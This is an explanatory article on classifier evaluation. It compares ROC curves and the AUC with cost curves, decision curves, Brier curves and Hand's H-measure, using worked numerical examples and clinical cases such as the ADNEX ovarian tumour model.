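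They advise stating the aim of the classification, then choosing a measure that fits it and explaining the choice. Ideally, they write, a single measure would capture everything one wanted to know about a method's performance and be enough to rank the candidates. When several aspects matter, one can report a profile of several measures, but they warn that the ranking may then be incomplete, because one classifier wins on some measures and loses on others, or may be circular.

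To see how a ranking can go in a circle, suppose three measures put classifiers X, Y and Z in these orders:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Sensitivity | Y | Z | X |
| Precision | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two measures out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so each classifier loses to another on most measures. The LC index can produce the same circle if an expert thinks three cost ratios are equally likely and compares the classifiers in pairs, because it also counts wins without regard to their size. An average cost avoids the problem by giving each classifier one value, so that all of them can be ranked together. A weighted sum of the measures in a profile also avoids it, but Hand and colleagues observe that such a sum is just another single measure.

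Their checklist covers only measures that use one threshold, so it leaves out both the AUC and Hand's own H-measure, which average over thresholds. They consider such averages useful when nobody knows the threshold at the time of choosing a classifier. But they warn that the resulting ranking of classifiers may not match how they perform in practice if the user then adopts one threshold, or if only a narrow range of thresholds matters. Adams and Hand had raised a similar objection 25 years earlier.

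In his papers from 2006, 2009 and 2024, Hand never asks for graphs to replace numbers altogether. He comes closest when discussing unknown class sizes, as when a classifier will be used on future populations with a different mix of classes. Hand and colleagues say that one cannot then reduce the confusion matrix to a single number. They offer three ways to proceed: showing a range of values, for example in a ROC curve; averaging over possible class sizes; or fixing one error rate and optimising the other. Only the first involves a graph. The software Hand offers in the 2009 paper prints several scalars alongside six plots, including the ROC curve with its hull and the minimum loss at each relative cost.

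### Why researchers still want a number

*Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2024), a guide to software for the H-measure, lists what a good measure needs. It must coherently capture the aspect of performance that matters, be intuitive enough for many researchers to adopt, and be quick to compute on large data sets. It must also be simple to report as one number for each combination of method and data set. Hand and Adams also wrote the 1999 paper on the LC index.

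One reason to use a single number is model selection. A program that tunes a classifier may try hundreds of settings and must keep one. It could discard only the settings whose ROC curves lie entirely below another's, but similar settings tend to produce curves that cross, so it might be left with most of them. A single number always lets the program choose, though a poor measure can lead to a poor choice. If the developers know roughly what range the error costs will fall in, they can have the program minimise expected cost over that range instead of maximising the AUC.

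Comparisons over many data sets are also hard to make with graphs. Drummond and Holte, who favour graphs, concede that neither ROC curves nor their own cost curves can effectively show results from several data sets in one plot, because each graph uses both of its dimensions on a single data set. Bradley compared nine algorithm variants on six data sets, which makes 54 average curves. A table of the 54 areas under those curves lets a reader quickly see which algorithms tend to do well. Drummond and Holte suspect that this convenience also tempts researchers to count wins, losses and draws and declare their algorithm the best overall, without asking when it is better.

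A single number also makes significance testing simpler. A researcher can decide in advance to compare two areas with DeLong's test and get one p-value. Testing at each PC(+) may show that one classifier is significantly better at low values and the other at high values, with too little evidence to tell in between. Those results are more useful to someone who knows their own PC(+), but they don't show which classifier is better overall, and running many tests increases the risk of a false finding unless the researcher corrects for it.

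Agreeing on a standard measure also makes it harder for researchers to choose one after seeing their results. Hand and colleagues quote Parker's warning that, with so many measures available, a researcher could "engineer 'better performance'" by picking the right one. The AUC leaves less room for this because it has no settings to adjust. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues estimate that more than 6,000 journal papers use it each year. Hand and Anagnostopoulos want researchers to think about each problem and describe the costs they expect, but they also see the value of a conventional default that gives everyone the same result from the same data. In 2009, Hand advised researchers to report both a result based on the costs they expect and one based on the default.

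## Which graphs show costs better than a ROC curve does?

Cost curves and decision curves show costs better than a ROC curve does because they directly plot the consequences of using a classifier. A cost curve gives the expected cost at every value of PC(+), which combines prevalence with the costs of misses and false alarms. A decision curve, which medical researchers prefer, gives the net benefit of acting on a model's predictions at each level of risk where a doctor might treat. Net benefit also depends on whether the model's scores are accurate as probabilities, so a decision curve can reveal errors in those probabilities that leave the ROC curve unchanged.

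### What is hard to see on a ROC graph

Drummond and Holte accept that a ROC graph contains the information needed to work out expected costs. Their complaint is that researchers can't get the answers to ordinary questions by looking at it. They list seven such questions and propose the cost curve as a graph that answers them at a glance:

| Question | On a ROC graph | On a cost curve |
|---|---|---|
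| What does the classifier cost at a given PC(+)? | Draw a line of the right slope and measure | Height of the curve |
| When does it beat giving every case the same label? | Compare slopes of lines from two corners | Where the curve is below both diagonals |
| When is one classifier cheaper than another? | Find the slope of a line touching both curves | Where one curve is below the other |
| How much cheaper is it? | Weight and add two distances | Vertical gap |
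| What is the average of several test runs? | Several methods, which disagree | Average height |
| How uncertain is the cost? | Intervals usually describe the two error rates instead | Band around the curve |
| When is a difference in cost significant? | Tests usually compare areas or curve shapes | Where the band around the difference excludes zero |

Drummond and Holte's *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)* illustrates the problem by applying naive Bayes to a public data set of sonar echoes. The classifier's ROC curve is well above the chance diagonal and looks good. But when the classes are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same, its error rate is about 30%, which Drummond and Holte consider adequate at best. The ROC graph does not mark this error rate.

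We can find the cost on a ROC graph with a ruler, using a construction that Drummond and Holte credit to Peter Flach. We draw a line through the classifier's point with slope m, again the slope of an equal-cost line, and measure how far from the left edge it meets the falling diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For classifier A's point (0, .4) and a slope of 3, the lines meet at (.15, .85), so A's cost is .15 of what it would be if A got every case wrong. We have to draw a new line for every other combination of prevalence and costs.

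### How a point becomes a line

If we divide the expected cost per case by the cost of getting every case wrong, π C_miss + (1 − π) C_alarm, we get

normalised expected cost = (1 − TPR) × PC(+) + FPR × (1 − PC(+)).

At a fixed threshold, TPR and FPR are constants, so this is the equation of a straight line. The line runs from a height of FPR at the left edge of the graph, where PC(+) is 0 and only false alarms matter, to 1 − TPR at the right edge, where PC(+) is 1 and only misses matter. When the two errors cost the same, the horizontal axis is prevalence and the vertical axis is the error rate.

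Classifier A's point (0, .4) becomes a line from 0 up to .6, (.2, .8) becomes a level line at .2, and (.6, 1) becomes a line from .6 down to 0. Calling every case negative gives the rising diagonal from 0 to 1, and calling every case positive gives the falling diagonal from 1 to 0. At each PC(+), a user who always picks the best threshold has a cost equal to the height of the lowest line. The lowest segments form the lower envelope, which is the usual cost curve.

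The envelope contains the same information as the convex hull. Each corner of the hull becomes a straight stretch of the envelope, and each hull segment with slope m becomes a corner at PC(+) = 1/(1 + m). Classifier A's hull has segments with slopes of 2 and 1/2, so its envelope bends at 1/3 and 2/3. A point below the hull, such as (.4, .8), becomes a line that is never lower than all the others.

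| PC(+) | 0 | .10 | .20 | .25 | .33 | .50 | .67 | .80 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | .06 | .12 | .15 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .12 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0 | .08 | .16 | .15 | .13 | .10 | .07 | .04 | 0 |
| Same label for every case | 0 | .10 | .20 | .25 | .33 | .50 | .33 | .20 | 0 |

The tie between A and B, which was hard to find on the ROC graph, is now a visible crossing at PC(+) = .25, where .6 × PC(+) equals .2 × (1 − PC(+)). The graph also shows that A's lead is never more than .04, while B's reaches .13.

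The area under the envelope is about .133 for A and .080 for B. This area is the classifier's average cost if every value of PC(+) is equally likely, and it could be an alternative to Hand's H-measure.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces graphs of this kind to the meteorologists Thompson and Brier and treats the machine-learning versions, including Adams and Hand's, as later rediscoveries. In medicine, Hilden and Glasziou published "regret graphs" in 1996, which plot the loss above the unavoidable minimum against prevalence or against one patient's probability of disease. Each regret graph requires exact costs, so patients who weigh the errors differently need different graphs, whereas a single cost curve covers them all.

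### Cost curves on real data

Drummond and Holte compared two classifiers on a public set of Japanese credit applications, with approved applications as the positives. One was a decision tree built by the program C4.5, and the other was a "stump" that decides on a single feature. Their lines cross at a PC(+) of .445. The tree has the lower expected cost below that value, and the stump does above it. In the data set, 44.5% of the applications are positive, so if both kinds of error cost the same, a table of error rates at that prevalence would show a tie. In a similar German data set, 70% of the applications are positive. If the Japanese lender's true share were that high, the stump would be the better choice.

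Drummond and Holte's sonar example concerns experiments by Pedro Domingos, who had tested ways of making classifiers sensitive to costs at ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. They roughly reproduced two of the methods, which duplicate or discard training cases from one class. Even with the best of the resulting trees at each PC(+), duplicating cases beat both always predicting positive and always predicting negative only when PC(+) was between .28 and .75, and discarding cases did so only between .25 and .82. About 53% of the cases are positive, so a ratio of 5:1 puts PC(+) near .85 or .19, depending on which error costs more, and a ratio of 10:1 puts it even closer to 1 or 0. At those ratios, giving every case the same label had a lower expected cost than using any of the trees, so it hardly matters which tree did better there. Drummond and Holte say they don't object to these particular experiments,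 but that ordinary ways of reporting results make this kind of problem easy to overlook.

Averaging test runs is also safer on a cost curve. Suppose one run puts a classifier at (.04, .4) on the ROC plot and another puts it at (.3, .8), with each point joined to the corners by straight lines. At a PC(+) of .39, both runs have a cost of .26, so the average of their cost curves is also .26. A common way to average ROC curves is to take the mean height at each false positive rate. In this example, that produces a curve whose lowest cost at the same PC(+) is .31, which is worse than either run.

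Drummond and Holte show uncertainty by resampling the test results and plotting a cost line for each new sample. In their example, a classifier correctly classifies 16 of 20 positives and 6 of 10 negatives. Their formula gives a standard error for its cost of about .15 at the left edge, .08 at a PC(+) of .75 and .09 at the right edge. The cost is least certain at the left edge because it depends only on the ten negatives there.

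The same approach can compare two classifiers tested on the same cases. In one example, the 90% bands around two classifiers overlap at every PC(+), but the difference between the classifiers is significant throughout because they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. In another, the difference is significant only when PC(+) is above .7.

### Where a ROC curve is still the better graph

Drummond and Holte would keep ROC curves. A user who must keep the false positive rate below a limit can draw a vertical line at that limit on the ROC graph and read off the best TPR directly. For the clinic with a limit of .40, the line meets classifier A's hull at a TPR of .90. Drummond and Holte show that a cost curve gives the same answer. We start at a height of .40 on the left edge and draw a line through the envelope's corner at (2/3, .20). It reaches the right edge at .10, which is one minus the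 same TPR.

A fixed workload is much harder to show on a cost graph. If staff can follow up only a certain number of cases, the possible operating points form a falling line on the ROC graph, and the best one is where that line meets the hull. On a cost graph, this line becomes a point outside the normal range of PC(+). The point is at −.125 when prevalence is 10%, and infinitely far away when the classes are the same size.

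ROC curves are also better when the task is to rank cases without classifying them, since expected cost can't be calculated without a threshold. They also show a classifier's many thresholds more clearly, as separate dots rather than overlapping cost lines.

### Decision curves

In medicine the usual graph is the decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It starts from how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile, which doctors may find easier to state than costs. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of surgery for an ovarian tumour. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery if the probability of cancer is at least 10%. A surgeon who accepts that threshold is willing to perform up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and so regards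 a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation.

In general, a threshold probability p makes a false alarm p/(1 − p) times as bad as a miss, so p equals one minus the relative cost c. If we count each true positive as one unit of benefit, then

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p),

where n is the number of cases. Take a prevalence of 5% and a p of .25, so that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm:

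| Policy | True positives per 100 | False positives per 100 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A at (0, .4) | 2 | 0 | .02 |
| Classifier B at (0, .2) | 1 | 0 | .01 |
| Classifier B at (.2, 1) | 5 | 19 | −.013 |
| Treat everyone | 5 | 95 | −.267 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's advantage of .01 is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 people with no extra false alarms. If p falls to .10, misses count for more and B, at (.2, 1), does better, with a net benefit of .029 against A's .020. The two tie at a p of about .14, which corresponds to a PC(+) of .25 at this prevalence.

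A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability p and normally includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one. It uses a fixed prevalence, usually that of the test data, so it can mislead if researchers assembled equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A cost curve is more convenient when prevalence is unknown.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, explains the two comparisons in terms of who gets treated. If the model flags a share s of patients, the formula becomes

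net benefit = s/(1 − p) × (share of flagged patients who are positive − p).

The model therefore beats treating no one exactly when more than a fraction p of the flagged patients are positive, and it beats treating everyone exactly when less than a fraction p of the unflagged patients are positive. In the table, B at (.2, 1) flags 24 people, of whom 5 (21%) are positive. That is less than 25%, so its net benefit is negative.

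#### A model for ovarian tumours

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate these measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, and its AUC was .91. At the 10% threshold it flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, which gives a net benefit of .44.

Operating on everyone would have given a net benefit of .43. Despite its high AUC, the model's gain at this threshold is worth between one and two extra true positives per 100 women, because nearly half the women had cancer and unnecessary surgery is given little weight. The model spared 296 women unnecessary surgery but missed 20 cancers, each of which counts as much as nine unnecessary operations. This is equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women with no cancers missed. ADNEX was better than operating on everyone or on no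 one at thresholds from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians considered reasonable.

### Why calibration shows up on one curve and not the other

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often cases are positive, so about 30% of the cases that score .30 should be positive. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, gives an extreme example of an uncalibrated model, which assigns .52 to every patient who has the disease and .51 to every other patient. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but a doctor could learn almost nothing about a patient's risk from the scores.

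Like the ROC curve, a lower envelope doesn't show whether the scores are accurate probabilities. To draw it, we pick the threshold that had the lowest cost on the test results at each PC(+), so only the order of the scores matters. To draw a decision curve, we set the threshold on the score itself at p, as a doctor who trusted the model would. If the scores are wrong, the doctor treats the wrong people and net benefit falls.

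Squaring classifier A's scores, which keeps their order, shows the difference. This table uses the ten test cases, half of them positive:

| | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | .80 | .80 |
| Area under the lower envelope | .133 | .133 |
| Positives predicted (sum of scores) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Positives found | 5 | 5 |
| Net benefit at p = .50 | .20 | .10 |
| Best possible net benefit at p = .50 | .30 | .30 |

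Flores and colleagues therefore describe the AUC as a measure of an ideally calibrated version of the model, not of the scores it produces.

Using a model at a new prevalence can do much more damage. Suppose a clinic with a prevalence of 5% treats classifier A's original scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at .25. It flags every positive but also four fifths of the negatives, so only 6% of the flagged patients are ill and the net benefit is −.20. The clinic can use Bayes' rule to correct for the change in prevalence, dividing the odds implied by each score by 19. A score of .95 then becomes .50 and one of .85 becomes .23, so only the highest-scoring case passes the threshold. The net benefit rises to .01, half the net benefit at the best threshold.

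Hoessly explains that a model that overestimates risk flags low-risk people for treatment, which can make using it worse than treating no one, especially at thresholds above the prevalence. A model that underestimates risk leaves high-risk people untreated, which can make using it worse than treating everyone, especially at thresholds below the prevalence.

A doctor who treats patients whose estimated risk is 25% or higher makes the same decision at 60% as at 90%, so scores do not have to be accurate everywhere. Flores and colleagues argue that calibration matters in the range of thresholds that users might need, which widens if prevalence is uncertain. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gives everyone a score equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to treat.

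#### Brier curves

The difference comes from how thresholds are chosen, not from the type of graph. Drummond and Holte plotted a second cost curve for naive Bayes on the sonar data, setting its threshold to match each PC(+) instead of searching for the best one. Its costs were higher than those on the lower envelope almost everywhere. When PC(+) was below .2 or above .7, the classifier did considerably worse than giving every case the same label.

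Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri developed this idea into the Brier curve in 2011. It sets the threshold at p, as a decision curve does, and plots loss against p, with a miss costing 2(1 − p) and a false alarm costing 2p. The area under it is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the scores and the outcomes (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). This is because the classifier misses a positive with score s whenever p is above s, and adding up 2(1 − p) from s to 1 gives (1 − s)². It wrongly flags a negative with score s whenever p is below s, and adding up 2p from 0 to s gives s².

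Classifier A has a Brier score of .194, of which .133 is the area under the lower envelope and .061 is loss from poor calibration. Squaring the scores raises the calibration loss to .074 but doesn't change the area under the lower envelope. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) considers the Brier curve more realistic than the lower envelope, because nobody can know the best thresholds in advance.

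Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show that Brier curves and decision curves are closely related. With the prevalence π,

net benefit = π − Brier loss/(2(1 − p)).

At any p, the model with the lower Brier loss therefore has the higher net benefit. They suggest adding an upper envelope to decision curves to show the net benefit that the same ranking could achieve with perfect calibration. In their simulation, 20% of 10,000 cases are positive, and the scores are normally distributed with a mean of .6 for positives, a mean of .4 for negatives, and a standard deviation of .12 for both. A score of .50 is equally likely in both classes, so a case with that score has a 20% chance of being positive, not 50%. The AUC of about .88 does not show this miscalibration, but the gap between the decision curve and its upper envelope does, and recalibration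 would help substantially at thresholds between .1 and .6.

The two graphs can give conflicting results when averaged over thresholds, because net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant, while the Brier curve holds the sum of the two costs constant. This problem led Adams and Hand to give up their loss difference plot. Millard and colleagues find that neither assumption holds in general. For instance, if two osteoporosis drugs have different treatment thresholds, the cost of a miss is the same for both only if the stronger drug's extra benefit exactly offsets its higher price. Researchers who need an average should work out the costs for the treatments in question.

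### What should clinical researchers report?

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They asked whether each is "proper", meaning that no wrong model can be expected to beat the true probabilities. They also asked whether it either leaves costs out entirely or takes proper account of them. Seventeen measures passed both tests. Accuracy failed the first, except at a threshold of .5. The guidance, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting at least the following:

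- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed rates
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group

The list includes the area under the ROC curve but not the curve itself. The reviewers found that the curve adds little once readers have the area and a measure of utility. Drummond and Holte take nearly the opposite view, preferring graphs to single numbers, though both groups want to see costs plotted.

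Researchers have been slow to adopt graphs that show costs. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of models for appendicitis in children, found that the AUC is still the dominant measure and that researchers seldom report decision curves. *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 guide for cancer doctors, advises against using a model that is poorly calibrated and offers no net benefit, even if its AUC is high.

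#### Does ROC analysis inform treatment at all?

The economist Charles Manski writes in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) that he is not aware of "any use of the ROC that coherently informs clinical decisions". A doctor knows the test result and wants the probability of illness, but sensitivity and the false positive rate give the probability of a positive result for people already known to have the illness or not. ROC analysis also applies one threshold to everybody, whereas the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile can differ between patients.

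This is a fair objection to choosing a treatment from the ROC curve or its area alone, but it goes too far if applied to every use of the curve. A user who also knows the prevalence and costs can find the best threshold from the curve's slope, and can use Bayes' rule to convert the two rates into the probability that a flagged patient is ill.

Manski accepts that conversion but notes that prevalence is often hard to measure, and proposes using a range of values. If prevalence is between 5% and 10%, then between 17% and 31% of the patients whom classifier A flags at (.2, .8) are ill. A doctor who treats patients when their chance of illness is at least 25% can't yet decide whether to treat those flagged, and a more precise estimate of the AUC would not help.

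Net benefit is also limited, because it takes the value of treatment as given. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can harm patients even if its discrimination or calibration is good after a hospital adopts it. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may do badly as a result, and the predictions will look accurate. Detecting such harm requires evidence on how patients fare when doctors use the model and when they don't.

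#### Why measure discrimination separately?

Even if net benefit is what matters to patients, the AUC can help explain why a model falls short. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, because it measures how well a model separates the two groups and was never meant to reflect costs. They agree that even the highest AUC does not by itself make a model useful.

ADNEX underestimated risk, which is a repairable fault. The test group had 23% more cancers than it predicted. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold for correct probabilities is 10%, but with ADNEX a threshold of 6% would have given a lower expected cost. Recalibration brought the predicted risks closer to the observed rates without changing the AUC. Recalibration can't help a model that ranks patients badly. Its developers need better predictors, but a low net benefit alone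 would not show this.

A predictor can add useful information while barely raising the AUC. In a study of 26,901 women that Cook describes, adding LDL cholesterol to a model based on age raised the AUC only from .70 to .71, although LDL was a strongly significant predictor of heart disease and stroke. Cook also points out that, for some patients, a new marker that triples risk would raise the ten-year risk estimate from 8% to 24%, enough to change the recommended treatment, while hardly affecting the AUC.

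Developers should not expect an AUC near 1 when they predict future illness. If true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a model that gives each person's exact risk has an AUC of .83, because some high-risk people stay well and some low-risk people fall ill.

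## Does the area under the curve use a different yardstick for each classifier?

The area under the curve (AUC) does use a different yardstick for each classifier if users choose their thresholds to minimise loss. Hand proved in a 2009 paper that the AUC is then equivalent to an average of the classifier's lowest expected losses over a range of relative costs, weighted according to the classifier's own scores. Ranking two classifiers by AUC therefore means assuming different error costs for each. Hand calls this incoherent because the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm depends on the problem, not the classifier. In the same paper, he proposed the H-measure, which applies the same cost weights to every classifier.

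### One cost, one threshold

Hand starts with a user who knows the relative cost c. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice of threshold, so we can scale them to add up to 1, with a miss costing c and a false alarm 1 − c. At prevalence π and threshold t, the expected loss per case is

Q(t; c) = c π F₊(t) + (1 − c)(1 − π)(1 − F₋(t)),

since F₊(t) is the share of positives that the classifier misses and 1 − F₋(t) is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags.

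We have already seen that a case scoring exactly at the best threshold has a chance of 1 − c of being positive. Its chance of being negative is therefore c, which gives

c = (1 − π) f₋(t) / f(t), with f(t) = π f₊(t) + (1 − π) f₋(t).

Here f₊ and f₋ are the densities of the two classes' scores, and f is the density of scores in the whole population. If the chance of being negative falls steadily as the score rises, each threshold is best for exactly one value of c. In Flach's example of two normal distributions with classes of equal size, a threshold of 1 is best when c = .5. A threshold of 0 is best only when c = .88, which makes a miss about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

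### From an average loss to the AUC

A user who doesn't know c can give each possible value a weight and average the minimum losses. Because every c has its own best threshold, a set of weights on costs is also a set of weights on thresholds. Suppose we weight each threshold by f(t), that is, by how often the classifier produces that score. The average loss is

L = ∫ Q(t; c(t)) f(t) dt.

The formula for c lets us replace c f(t) with (1 − π) f₋(t), and (1 − c) f(t) with π f₊(t). Then

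L = π(1 − π) ∫ [F₊(t) f₋(t) + (1 − F₋(t)) f₊(t)] dt.

The first term integrates to the chance that a random positive scores below a random negative. The second gives the chance that a random negative scores above a random positive, which is the same event. Each is 1 − AUC, so

L = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

At a given prevalence, the classifier with the larger area always has the lower L. But two classifiers usually have different score distributions f, and the same threshold usually corresponds to a different c for each, so the AUC averages their losses using different weights for the possible costs.

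Hand and Till noticed in 2001 that the AUC weights thresholds by the mixture of scores. In 2005 Hand suggested using a fixed distribution of thresholds instead, but by 2009 he had concluded that this did not fully solve the problem. A threshold of .6 may be right for c = .3 with one classifier and for c = .5 with another, so fixed weights on thresholds still produce weights on costs that differ from one classifier to another.

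### The weights for classifiers A and B

With a finite test set, the derivation applies to the convex hull, because a threshold below the hull is never the best one for any c. Each straight segment of the hull corresponds to a single value of c, and its weight is the share of cases that fall in it. For example, classifier A's segment from (0, .4) to (.2, .8) covers two positives and one negative. That is three tenths of the ten cases, and one third of them are negative, so the area under A's hull puts a weight of .3 on c = 1/3. The full sets of weights, with equal classes, are:

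| Relative cost c | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in A's area | .2 | 0 | .3 | .3 | .2 |
| Weights in B's area | .1 | .5 | 0 | 0 | .4 |

Half of B's weight is on c = 1/5, where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, but A's area gives that value of c no weight. The weights at c = 0 and c = 1 add no loss, since a user who doesn't mind misses can call every case negative and one who doesn't mind false alarms can call every case positive.

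A's minimum loss is .10 at both c = 1/3 and c = 2/3, so its average is .3 × .10 + .3 × .10 = .06. The formula gives the same result from the area under A's hull, .88, since 2 × .5 × .5 × .12 = .06. B's minimum loss at c = 1/5 is .08, and its average is .5 × .08 = .04, which matches its hull area of .92. We can also average each classifier's losses with the other's weights:

| | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
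|---|---|---|
| With A's weights | .06 | .03 |
| With B's weights | .03 | .04 |

Ranking by area compares the .06 in the first row with the .04 in the second. A user whose beliefs matched A's weights would prefer B by a wider margin than this .02 difference, and a user whose beliefs matched B's weights would prefer A. Hand likens ranking by area to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the two numbers to decide who is taller.

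The weights spread out as a classifier improves, though their mean is always the share of negatives, here .5. Useless scores leave every case with the same probability of being negative, so all the weight falls on a single cost. With a perfect classifier, each case's probability is 0 or 1, so all the weight falls on those two costs. A larger test set would give A and B smoother weights than these few spikes, but the weights would still differ unless the classifiers had the same hull.

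### Does the problem depend on costs?

Someone might escape the argument by refusing to talk about costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, try to close off this route by averaging accuracy instead of loss. If we draw the threshold at random from the classifier's own mixture of scores, the expected accuracy is

π²/2 + (1 − π)²/2 + 2π(1 − π) AUC.

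For our ten cases this is .65 for classifier A and .67 for B. The average again uses a different distribution of thresholds for each classifier. To make thresholds comparable, Hand and Anagnostopoulos convert all scores to true probabilities. A threshold of .9 then means the same thing for every method, and they argue that it would be irrational to think that .9 is a likely choice with logistic regression but an unlikely one with a random forest.

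They accept that the AUC is coherent in one setting, where only a fixed share of cases can be investigated. If a fraud team has such a limit, whether it flags a transaction depends on how many others score higher. The probability threshold then has to vary between classifiers, but an average over different workloads can use the same distribution of workloads for all of them. They still consider the AUC a poor choice here, because it treats investigating almost no transactions as just as likely as investigating almost all of them. Defenders of the AUC also base their arguments on other ways of choosing the threshold.

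### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to choose the weights on c first and use them for every classifier. If u(c) is the chosen density and T(c) the classifier's best threshold at each cost, the average minimum loss is

L = ∫₀¹ Q(T(c); c) u(c) dc.

To turn this into a score between 0 and 1, we compare it with the loss of a classifier whose scores carry no information. The best policy then is to call every case negative when c is below 1 − π and every case positive when c is above it, so

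L_max = π ∫ c u(c) dc + (1 − π) ∫ (1 − c) u(c) dc,

where the first integral runs from 0 to 1 − π and the second from 1 − π to 1. The H-measure is

H = 1 − L/L_max.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos explain it as the fraction by which a classifier reduces the expected minimum loss, compared with having no useful scores.

Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution as the default for u. Its density, 6c(1 − c), peaks at c = .5, where the two errors are equally bad, and falls to zero at both ends. Hand considered weighting every c equally but found it implausible, because few real problems leave open whether the two errors are equally serious or one is vastly worse.

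With equal classes, the calculation for our two classifiers is short:

| Classifier | Range of c | Best point | Loss at c | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/3 | (0, .4) | .3c | .0167 |
| A | 1/3 to 2/3 | (.2, .8) | .1 | .0481 |
| A | 2/3 to 1 | (.6, 1) | .3(1 − c) | .0167 |
| B | 0 to 1/5 | (0, .2) | .4c | .0054 |
| B | 1/5 to 1 | (.2, 1) | .1(1 − c) | .0410 |

The totals are .0815 for A and .0464 for B, while L_max is .1563. A's H is therefore .48 and B's is .70. Equal weights on every c would give .47 and .68.

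So far B has had both the higher H-measure and the higher AUC, but the H-measure also depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, with the same Beta(2,2) weights, H is .41 for A and .32 for B, while the AUCs remain .80 and .84. The two classifiers tie at a PC(+) of .25, which now corresponds to c = .75, and 84% of the weight lies below that value, where A has the lower loss. Hand thinks a measure of loss must depend on prevalence, since the number of errors of each kind depends on how many cases are in each class. As a result, two studies of the same classifier can report different values of H simply because the prevalence differs among their patients.

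If the future prevalence is uncertain, Hand and Anagnostopoulos suggest averaging H over a distribution of prevalences, again with Beta(2,2) as the default.

### A different default for unequal classes

Researchers who tried the H-measure on rare classes soon found its symmetric default unsuitable. In one dataset 2.4% of cases were positive, and in another 0.032%. If both kinds of error are equally serious, calling every case in such a population negative produces very little loss. In practice, though, missing a rare positive is usually the more serious error. A bank that wrongly queries a card payment pays for a phone call, while a missed fraud may cost it thousands of dollars.

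Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore moved the peak. They chose the cost ratio implied by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. With 1,000 legitimate payments for every fraud, a missed fraud at the peak counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. Their new default is

Beta(1 + share of positives, 1 + share of negatives).

This formula is easy to misapply because its variable is the relative cost of a false alarm, while our c is the relative cost of a miss. For c, the parameters swap places, giving Beta(1 + share of negatives, 1 + share of positives). At a prevalence of 10%, c follows Beta(1.9, 1.1) and peaks at .9, where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Keeping the original order would put the peak at .1 and treat false alarms as nine times as bad as misses.

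Hand and Anagnostopoulos state that the new default reduces to the old Beta(2,2) when the classes are equally large. It doesn't, because 1 + .5 is 1.5 and the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5). Their statement is true of another option that they considered, Beta(2, 1/π), but they rejected that one because swapping the labels of the two classes would change the result. It would also be true of their chosen family if the two parameters added up to 4 instead of 3. The slip makes little difference to our classifiers when the classes are equal, but changing the default matters much more at a prevalence of 10%:

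| Prevalence | Weights on c | H of A | H of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Beta(2,2), the 2009 default | .48 | .70 |
| 50% | Beta(1.5, 1.5), the 2012 default | .47 | .69 |
| 10% | Beta(2,2), the 2009 default | .41 | .32 |
| 10% | Beta(1.9, 1.1), the 2012 default | .43 | .43 |

A leads clearly under the first default but is nearly tied under the second. Published values of H are comparable only if the researchers used the same default and their data had similar prevalences.

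The new default is also very broad. At a prevalence of 1%, it peaks where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, yet about a quarter of its weight falls where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Researchers with a better idea of how bad each error is can move the peak to their own estimate and narrow the distribution by making its two parameters add up to more than 3.

#### Software

The H-measure is easy to compute once you have the hull. The R package that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe takes a "severity ratio", the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If the user leaves it out, the code in *R/library_metrics.R* sets it to the number of positives divided by the number of negatives. CRAN (2019), the archive of R packages, hosts the package, and a Python package, hmeasure, computes the same measure for two-class problems.

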